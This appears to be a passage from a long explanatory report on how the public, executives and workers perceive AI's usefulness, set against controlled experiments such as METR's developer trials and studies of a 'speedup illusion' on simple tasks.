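Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. Rainie and Anderson asked people to choose between two statements, that AI will undermine our sense of purpose or that it will help us find more of it, and 64 percent chose the first. There was no middle option, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side. Pew's question on concern and excitement has a middle option, which more than a third of respondents choose, so its 52 percent is not directly comparable with the 64 percent.

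Some poll questions are outdated by the time they are asked. In its daily question for November 21, 2026, YouGov asked whether AI "will be able to" solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't, although AI had already begun to do so. A person who knew this and a person who expected it to happen in 2050 would both have to answer yes.

People can also rate AI's ability highly but not want it. In late 2025 Anthropic commissioned a poll of 51,993 Americans through YouGov. According to Oracore's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75 percent judged AI as good as or better than humans at research, and 44 percent did so for service and support. Nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even where they rated its ability highly. None of these polls asked people what they would pay for a product, which would measure perceived value more directly than asking how they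 feel about a technology.

Polling companies have also begun to sell surveys in which AI models answer in place of people. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that these surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

### Anthropic's surveys of the public and its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own employees mostly the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published in October, compares the answers, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), describes the method in detail. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic's internal poll drew 1,334 replies from all departments. One set of questions listed eight tasks,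 from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert, whether or not any company chose to use it.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. They differed greatly on the future.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
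| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' hours | 75% |
| A task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Respondents in the two surveys agree about what AI can do now but not about how much time it saves. Staff were more than twice as likely to report that AI cuts a task to a quarter of its former length, and beliefs about time savings account for the largest part of the difference in implied growth. The researchers calculated the growth figures of 5.4 and 17.1 percent by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so the figures depend on that model too and are not respondents' own forecasts. By comparison,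 the American economy grew 2.2 percent last year.

Sina's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026) reports that most staff also expected unemployment above 12 percent in 2030, while most American workers expected 8 percent or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers infer that the groups share a view of how the labour market works but have had different experiences of AI.

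Anthropic's staff may be better informed than the public. They have larger budgets for AI and often try models before release, and Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. Occupation also matters, since respondents in technology, business and finance expected AI to take over more of their work than mechanics and transport workers did. But people who doubt that AI will improve quickly are less likely to take a job at an AI company, and Anthropic's staff had a reason to hope for rapid progress because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The survey cannot separate knowledge from these other influences, and the agreement of 91 percent of those who replied does not prove them right.

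The published percentages make the public look more confident than it was, because the researchers left out adults who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 percent depending on the question. If that range holds for the Nobel question, the 39 percent becomes 31 to 34 percent of everyone asked. Opinions were also changing quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39 percent had risen to 44 percent, a change too large to be chance in samples of this size.

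An AI company's survey can be good evidence about the public if an outside firm does the polling and the company publishes the method, as Anthropic did. Readers can also give more weight to results that embarrass the company. In Anthropic's late-2025 poll of Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Surveys of a company's own customers are a poorer guide. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with users of its chatbot Claude who accepted an invitation to talk to an AI interviewer. The interviews are detailed, but they largely leave out people who had tried Claude and given up, or who dislike talking to machines.

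### Does the public overrate or underrate AI?

People seem to overestimate how much time AI saves on small jobs and underestimate how fast it is improving. The first error is better documented. Yu and colleagues measured it, though with a 2024 model. A person may correctly believe that a chatbot can write a thank-you note but wrongly expect that asking for one will be quicker than writing it.

Evidence for the second error comes mostly from comparing the public with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for 68 forecasts about AI. Stanford HAI reports that on questions about capabilities, the two groups agreed only 9 percent of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71 percent of cases. The median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10 percent of American working hours by 2030, compared with about 18 percent for the experts.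 The experts could also be wrong, but forecasters like Cotra have tended to guess too low, and if these experts did too, the public's error is larger.

The public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved one. The public also expected AI to use more electricity than the experts did. Someone who reads mostly about spectacular breakthroughs and power stations might well give these answers and still underrate how much ordinary office work AI can do.

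Experts and the public disagree about AI's benefits even more than about its abilities. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73 percent of AI experts and 23 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Pew's experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so they knew more about the technology but also had careers that depended on it.

### Differences between countries

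People in Asia are more hopeful about AI than people in North America and Europe. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, more than 80 percent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In China, 78 percent thought AI would help them get things done in less time, compared with 56 percent across all countries. In the United States, 33 percent expected AI to improve their own job, compared with a global average of 40 percent.

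Part of the difference may come from who answers the surveys. An online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG found that more than 80 percent of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. In broader adoption data from the same Stanford HAI report, the pattern is reversed, and use is higher in richer countries. Nigerian respondents in the online survey were disproportionately urban and educated.

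Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which the share of their tasks that people said AI could do was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. According to the report, this may be because AI can replace more of the work people do in poorer countries, but its survey reaches people who use AI more than most. It is safer to compare each country with itself over time. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain.

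### News coverage and adoption

In *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) concludes that press coverage helped lead university students to adopt ChatGPT. Pedersen collected 91 articles mentioning ChatGPT that appeared in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and in *The Economist* up to May 20, 2023, and studied the 55 that touched on education. Of these, 27 stressed the overwhelming scope of what AI could do, 18 predicted job losses, and 19 dealt with fear or threats to human existence. Pedersen counts both awe and dread as hype. However, ChatGPT became famous and popular at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the coverage contributed to its popularity.

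The count shows how two publications wrote about ChatGPT. Pedersen did not measure whether students read the articles or whether those who did were more likely to use it. The timing also weakens the argument. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and Pedersen cites a poll in which 30 percent of college students had used it for schoolwork in 2022, so many students had started within a month, before five of the six months of coverage. Pedersen also gives a simpler reason for ChatGPT's appeal, that it was free and wrote passable essays almost instantly.

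National figures also cannot show whether news coverage leads people to use AI. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025, and use grew over the same period. Coverage may have led people to try AI, but widespread use also attracts coverage, and the release of a much better model increases both. Almost anything that rose steadily over those years would correlate with AI use. Concern about AI levelled off after 2023 while people went on hearing more about it, so concern does not simply rise with coverage.

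Better evidence would come from differences in coverage unrelated to the product. For example, a chatbot released on the day of an election or a major earthquake gets less coverage than one released in a quiet week. If products launched on busy news days regularly gained fewer users than equally good ones launched on quiet days, coverage would be the likely cause.

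## Surveys of executives and workers: what they say AI has done for them

Surveys of executives and workers cover what AI has done in respondents' own firms or jobs, which they have at least seen for themselves, while public polls mostly cover AI in general. Reported gains range from almost none across a whole firm to a doubling of the value of one person's work. Much of that range comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

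### What executives told central banks

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They used standing panels, three of them run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, check their positions and don't pay them. Paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate made up as many as 80 percent of respondents.

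| | Firms using AI | Executives reporting no effect on productivity over the past three years | Average productivity gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

The 69 percent includes firms that use generative AI, robots, self-driving vehicles or machine learning on their data. The most common use was generating text with a language model, at 41 percent of firms. Three of the four surveys also give firms with more employees more weight, which raises the figure because large firms adopt AI more often. Yotzov and colleagues cite other estimates for 2025 that range from 18 percent of American businesses in a Census Bureau survey to 88 percent of organizations in a McKinsey survey.

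The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. More than a quarter did not use it at work, 41 percent used it for up to an hour a week, and 7 percent used it for more than five hours. The average is approximate because respondents chose from four bands and the researchers assigned each band a value, such as half an hour for "up to 1 hour". Use was rising quickly. Among the British executives, the average went from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

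Yotzov and colleagues measured productivity by asking executives how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The options were a large or small increase, no effect, or a small or large decrease, with 5 percent as the line between small and large. In the paper's latest version, from March 2026, 89 percent reported no effect on productivity and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. In the February version, the share reporting no impact on either was "over 80%", which is compatible with the later figures because an executive may report an effect on one and not the other. Counting a small change as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, the researchers found an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent over the three years.

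Fortune's headline *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) can be misread as a 90 percent failure rate for AI projects, because almost a third of the firms in the four-country survey used no AI and could hardly report an effect. If all of them answered "no effect", the 11 percent of firms that reported a change make up about 16 percent of those using AI. Others had only just started using it. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent during 2025. The question also misses gains that don't change sales per employee. If an accounting firm's staff finish each report an hour sooner but the firm keeps the same clients and headcount, its sales per employee stay the same, and its finance chief would be right to report no effect.

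Executives may also describe AI differently to investors than in a central bank's survey, because praising AI to investors may help the share price and answering a survey does not. Fortune counts 374 S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on their earnings calls. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), firms increasingly credit AI on these calls when they discuss productivity improvements.

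The executives who reported so little effect expected much more in the next three years. On average, they forecast a productivity gain of 1.4 percent, nearly five times the gain they reported for the past three years, although 60 percent still expected no effect. They also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a cut of 1.2 percent, while about 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions in December 2025 expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

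Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecasts partly because executives in these panels have predicted their own firms' sales and employment well. In one comparison of almost 36,000 forecasts, firms that expected their sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than other firms' saw them grow about 5 points faster, so the forecasts were informative but exaggerated the differences between firms. Executives also have years of experience predicting next year's sales but very little predicting what AI will do.

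*Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes a Bank of England report from November 2026 in which firms on the same British panel estimate that AI has raised their productivity by around 0.5 percent over the past three years, up from an estimate of less than 0.3 percent a year earlier. The Bank translates the new figure into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. AI would have to add more than 0.6 points a year to reach the 1.9 percent that British executives forecast.

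### Two answers from the same finance chief

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The latest version, from May 2026, uses 734 responses, and the March version used nearly 750. More than half of the firms had spent money on AI in 2025, but most of them spent fairly little. For 2026, the median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 and the median larger firm $300,000, or $357 and $258 per employee. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training.

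The executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. Separately, they estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and its number of employees. Baslandze and colleagues used these two answers to calculate a second figure, the implied productivity gain:

Δln(Y/L) = Δln Y − Δln L

Here Y is revenue, L is the number of employees, and Δln is the growth that the executive attributes to AI. The implied gain is the revenue growth attributed to AI minus the employment growth attributed to AI. It averaged 0.6 percent in 2025, a third of the reported gain.

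For example, the CFO of a wholesaler with 100 employees and $50 million in revenue might say that AI raised output per worker by "5.1 to 10%", raised revenue by "1 to 5%" and made little or no change to employment. The researchers count each answer as roughly the middle of its range, which gives 7.5, 3 and 0 percent. The reported gain in output per worker is 7.5 percent. The implied gain is the change in revenue minus the change in employment, 3 − 0 = 3 percent, which would take revenue per employee from $500,000 to $515,000. If the CFO had instead said that AI cut employment by 1 to 5 percent, the implied gain would be 3 − (−3) = 6 percent.

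The paper's appendix shows that the median firm reported no productivity gain for 2025, and at least three-quarters of firms had no implied gain. The averages therefore come from a minority of firms that saw an effect. Collecting answers in ranges also makes them imprecise, since a true gain of 1 percent counts as 3 percent. Baslandze and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference between the two figures by recalculating them with the lower and upper ends of each range, and the gap remained.

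Both figures are self-reports, although the abstract of the March version calls one "perceived" and the other "measured." A CFO can look up the firm's revenue but has to estimate how much of it would have disappeared without AI. The 1.2-point gap between the two averages is therefore a difference between two opinions held by the same people, and the true gain could be lower than 0.6 percent or higher than 1.8 percent.

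Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay. Staff may work faster straight away, while the firm needs time to learn, reorganize and turn the improvement into sales. Economists gave the same explanation for the productivity paradox of the computer age. As support, Baslandze and colleagues point out that the reported gain for 2025 is close to the implied gain that the executives expect for 2026, which is also 1.8 percent, and that the two figures are close in all four sectors they studied.

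This is weak support, because the 2026 figure is a forecast that the same people made in the same questionnaire. They expect revenue to catch up, but over-optimistic CFOs would expect that too. They also forecast a reported gain of 3.0 percent for 2026, so the gap between the reported and implied gains is 1.2 points in both years. A steady delay could produce this pattern, but so could a steady habit of overrating what AI does for output. If the delay explanation is right, the implied gain should reach about 1.8 percent for 2026 and about 3 percent for 2027, ideally in the firms' accounts as well as in their CFOs' answers.

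The gap between reported and implied productivity gains may depend partly on why firms invested. In the March version, firms that invested largely to make production more efficient reported gains 1.1 percentage points higher than other investing firms, but their implied gains were no higher. Firms that invested to reach or serve customers better had implied gains 0.8 points higher, although their reported gains were no higher. This makes sense because a new customer brings in revenue at once, while a faster internal process brings in none until the firm sells more.

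The efficiency-minded firms expected higher implied gains in 2026, which fits the delay explanation. Firms that invested to improve management decisions also reported gains 1.1 points higher in 2025, but even their forecasts for 2026 showed no higher implied gain. Better decisions may take more than a year to affect implied gains, or executives may overrate how much AI helps them make decisions.

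The two surveys of executives also show that estimates of AI's effect depend on the question asked. American executives put its effect on sales per employee at less than 0.3 percent over three years, while the CFOs put its effect on output per worker at 1.8 percent in a single year. The surveys took place at about the same time, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped run both, but their samples differed, so wording may not be the only cause of the gap.

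### Managers, staff and the hours they say they save

Executives report saving more time with AI than their staff do. Section, a company that sells AI training and software, surveyed 5,000 office workers in autumn 2025 for *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026). They worked for organizations with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. Of those surveyed, 24 percent said AI saved them no time, 44 percent said it saved them less than four hours a week, and 14 percent said it saved them eight hours or more. SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees on AI* breaks the results down by rank. Among workers who do not manage anyone, 40 percent said they saved no time, while 40 percent of executives said they saved more than eight hours a week. Only 2 percent of the non-managers said they saved more than 12 hours, according to Futurism.

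AI probably does help executives more than workers, which explains part of this split. In Section's survey, 57 percent of top executives used AI for work every day, and non-managers were the least likely to have clear access to a tool or any training. A claims handler whose employer has not bought a licence has no time savings from AI to report. Executives also spend much of their day reading, writing and summarizing, which chatbots do well.

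The executives' figure is still hard to reconcile with how little other executives use AI. In the four-country survey, conducted weeks later, only 7 percent of senior executives used AI for more than five hours a week. To save eight hours with five hours of AI use, an executive would have to do 13 hours' worth of work in those five hours, or 2.6 hours' worth in each. That is possible when drafting documents, but it would be surprising if four in ten executives managed it. The two groups do differ, since Section surveyed only large organizations.

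In a later edition of the report, published in June 2026, Section asked about the workplace as a whole. It found that 57 percent of top executives and 18 percent of non-managers said AI was widely integrated into workflows. Differences in personal use cannot fully explain this gap, because both groups were describing their organizations. Executives may hear mostly about successful projects, possibly because some employees exaggerate to their bosses, as Hale reported. Section also found that the share of workers using AI at least weekly had risen to 67 percent, from 55 percent the previous autumn, although the new survey covered only Americans.

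ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries for its *Global Talent Barometer 2026* and found that regular use of AI had risen by 13 percent in a year while confidence in the technology had fallen by 18 percent. Some workers may have tried AI and been disappointed, while others may doubt their own ability to keep up with it. Some may also be using AI because their employers press them to, rather than because they are convinced of its value, but the survey does not establish the cause.

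Figures for hours saved also depend on which workers are counted. According to the consultancy BCG (2026), 42 percent of frontline workers who regularly use AI say it saves them at least a full workday a week. That is three times the share in Section's survey, which includes people who never use AI, and more than four times the 9 percent that Lazer and colleagues found among all American workers. A company that gives everyone a licence and expects BCG's result will probably be disappointed, because regular users are people who already find AI useful. BCG also found that 66 percent of these users get little or no guidance on what to do with the time, so even a real saving may not benefit the employer.

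### Technical workers' estimates

Programmers and researchers give much higher estimates than executives. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed two months to do a month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value. Many answers did not match, which suggests that respondents were making up numbers on the spot.

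The respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. AI improved greatly over this period, so growth is plausible even if the estimates themselves are too high. METR examined the seven people who answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of two of these people's work, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

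METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about an earlier METR experiment in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and METR's best guess is that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

A technical worker's value can in principle double while the firm gains only 2 percent, as happens if one employee in fifty produces twice as much and the other 49 produce the same as before. METR's respondents are also unusual, since half of them regularly used Claude Code, a programming agent.

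METR suggests that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than the workers themselves. Section's results are a reason not to ask people too high in the hierarchy. The best person to ask is probably a manager who sees the finished work and has to deal with its errors.

### The widely quoted failure figures

The best-known claim that AI fails in business is that 95 percent of company pilots produce nothing. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The measure therefore depended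 on what people said in interviews, and it excluded modest gains.

The denominator is an even bigger problem, because the 95 percent includes organizations that never ran a pilot. Of the organizations studied, 60 percent had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had succeeded with one, so the success rate among those that ran a pilot was one in four. A much larger share, 40 percent, had successfully put general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT to use. The figures also describe the first half of 2025, when METR's estimate of the longest task AI could manage was closer to an hour than to a day. They do not show that 95 percent of AI projects fail today, or that workers at those organizations got no benefit from AI.

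In the consultancy PwC's annual survey of 4,454 chief executives, published in January 2026, 56 percent said AI had neither raised revenue nor lowered costs over the previous 12 months. Another 12 percent reported both, and the remaining third reported one of the two. Platformer summarized the 56 percent as "getting nothing out of AI", but AI can have benefits that this question doesn't cover. A hospital whose doctors finish their notes before going home may have happier doctors and fewer resignations without higher revenue or lower costs that year. The 56 percent also did not all lose money on AI, since some had spent very little. Still, a chief executive who expected AI to pay for itself within a year would have reason to be disappointed.

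Section's survey also found that 97 percent of the workforce use AI "poorly or not at all". Section scored workers on their knowledge, their use of AI and practical tests of skill, and counted only those who had built AI into their regular work as using it well. Section sells training to help workers meet this standard, under which someone who uses a chatbot every day to look things up and correct emails uses it poorly. Yet 76 percent of the same workers said that AI saved them at least some time.

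## Controlled experiments: the gains users get and the gains they think they get

People who estimate how much AI has helped them have to guess how the same work would have gone without it. A controlled experiment replaces that guess with a comparison group. Researchers who also ask participants how much time they think AI saved them can measure the perception gap directly.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

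The best-known example is a METR trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models at the time.

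The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. METR defined the effect of AI as

S = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24 percent, and after the trial they estimated that the saving had been 20 percent. AI had actually increased their task time by 19 percent, so the gap between the perceived and measured effects was 39 percentage points. Outside experts were even further off. METR described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted time savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

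The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, runs from 2 to 39 percent slower, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The raw difference in times was 34 percent, but METR adjusted for the AI tasks being slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The developers reported their own times, but it is easier to record how long a task took than to imagine how long it would have taken with other tools, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they measured the outcome in other ways.

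The developers misjudged only the direction of AI's effect. They could tell which tasks would be long, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They also spent somewhat more time with no activity on screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

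Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better. Lack of practice with Cursor seems a weaker explanation, since developers who had used it before the trial slowed down by a similar amount.

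Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. It can be reasonable to prefer a slower method that is less tiring, so the developers' high opinion of AI may have reflected a real benefit, even though they were wrong about its effect on their speed.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, when the best models could manage software tasks of about an hour, so it cannot show whether the agents of late 2026 slow anyone down. Even then, Becker and colleagues warned that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding more likely to last is that professionals with years of experience, who had just spent many hours using the tools, still believed AI had helped when it had not.

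### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
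| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having had no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up, and by more than the table shows, because the trial missed many of the cases in which AI helps most.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI saves no time on eight of them and cuts the other two to an hour each, so all ten take 42 hours instead of 50, a saving of 16 percent. But each task she submits to the trial has an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI, and she doesn't want to spend five hours on something that could take one. She therefore submits only the other eight tasks, and the trial measures no saving. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back tasks for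 this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

Some developers refused to take part, which the lower pay made more likely, and this biases the sample in the same way. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Some developers also submitted tasks and then did not finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, only the quicker ones remain, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

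Task times are hard to measure when developers do other work while an agent runs. A developer might start an agent at ten o'clock, work on something else, and come back at noon to spend 20 minutes checking the result. She could report 20 minutes or two hours and 20 minutes. The longer time makes the AI look slow although it took little of her attention, while the shorter one leaves out any time she lost on her other work because of the interruption. The error can therefore make the AI look slower or faster than it is, and METR considers the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

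The missing tasks and people make the estimate too low, which is why METR calls it a likely lower bound. But developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help, and METR's first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. If they misjudged which tasks AI would speed up, the missing tasks bias the estimate less than METR supposes. Such misjudgment seems less likely with the newer tools, because it is hard to mistake a two-hour task for a 20-hour one. METR also points out that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, and it calls its data very weak evidence about how much AI's effect has grown since early 2025.

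### The speedup illusion on simple tasks

The participants in METR's trials were specialists doing difficult work. Yu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, found a similar misjudgment among ordinary adults doing tasks of under five minutes. Their three experiments with 2,691 people include the comparison of expected and actual savings on 24 small tasks. They call the misjudgment a *speedup illusion* and define it by an inequality:

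t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

Here t_H is the average time that people need for a task on their own, t_A is the average time with AI, and the hats mark the times that people predicted. The left side is the predicted saving and the right side is the actual one. In seconds per task, the figures are

99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7 > 93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5

People expected AI to save them 56 percent of their time, but it saved 8 percent. The expected saving was 48.2 seconds larger than the actual one. People overestimated their time without AI by 5.3 seconds (99.0 − 93.7) and underestimated their time with it by 42.9 seconds (86.2 − 43.3), so nearly nine-tenths of the error came from misjudging the AI. They knew roughly how long it takes to write a thank-you note, but did not account for the time spent explaining to a chatbot which note they wanted.

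The easy tasks, which took ten seconds longer with AI, included adding 27 and 56 and naming the color that white and black make when mixed. Forty-one percent of all requests to the chatbot were the task's instructions, copied and pasted. The time comparison leaves out a small gain in quality because Yu and colleagues first discarded wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7 percent of the answers from people working alone and 2.3 percent of those from people using AI.

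People also used the chatbot more than predicted, on 47 percent of the tasks instead of 33. For five of the tasks, including the sum, almost nobody predicted using AI (2.3 percent on average), but between 21 and 54 percent of participants did. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, so the experiment is a better guide to AI built into an email program than to AI that people have to open separately. Some participants used the chatbot only to check an answer or out of curiosity.

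The third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects the error. Some participants had to do two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group did none. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. The control group used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference came from having used AI, not from having worked without it. Using AI first also made people less likely to agree that they could do the later tasks faster alone, although participants who chose AI took about seven seconds longer.

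Free trials and compulsory training sessions can therefore raise later use even if the product saves no time, and the new users may become more convinced that it does. But Yu and colleagues measured the effect only minutes after the first use, and people may have just carried on with what they were doing. The result is much weaker evidence of what an office will do six months after a training day.

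In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a companion experiment with 1,237 people, the same team (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI lowered perceived effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change the average time taken. They suggest that the illusion arises because people mistake a task that feels easier for one that is quicker. People who said they disliked thinking expected AI to save more time. Frequent AI users misjudged the time saved as much as less frequent users did.

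The companion experiment also found that AI saved time, 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and none on the easy ones. The larger study is consistent with this, because people saved 7.5 seconds on average but lost ten on the easier half, which implies a saving of about 25 seconds on the harder half. Taken individually, only three of the 24 tasks became significantly faster, and all three involved a fair amount of text: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarizing a long article and editing a long passage. On a logic puzzle, people expected to save more than two minutes but lost almost two, mostly because they had to read the chatbot's long and confusing explanation. The chatbot was again GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably do better on the puzzle.

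### Trials that found real gains

Many experiments have found that AI does help, with the longest record in programming. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56 percent faster. Becker and colleagues object that such a server resembles many examples in the model's training data, which gives the AI an unusual advantage. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, like one they might do at work, and found that the company's AI tools from the summer of 2024 saved about 21 percent of their time. They stress that the estimate is imprecise.

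The largest trials took place inside companies. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in trials with 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed about 26 percent more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for approval), with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Pull requests are an imperfect measure because a developer can split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before they were randomly assigned.

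Outside programming, the best-known evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. The study was not a randomized trial, but it compared workers who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it, and found that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least experienced workers gained the most. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

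Newer experiments with beginners have found similar results. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave AI to a random subset of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks that went beyond their training, AI raised the apprentices' productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points, and gains tended to be largest on the tasks that apprentices without AI did worst. Immediately afterwards, the apprentices given AI understood the tasks no worse than the others did. Apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more from it.

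These results can be reconciled with METR's slowdown. AI gives beginners knowledge they lack, such as the right reply to a customer or the syntax of an unfamiliar language. A developer with five years on a project already has most of that knowledge and still has to read whatever the AI writes. An employer with mostly expert staff should therefore not expect the average gain measured in a trial on trainees, even with the same tool.

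Gains that depend on the tool can also look like learning. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 participants in which some consultants received ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data-science tasks outside their skills. They scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they did better than the control group. A consultant who now believes that she can do data science is therefore right only while she has access to the tool.

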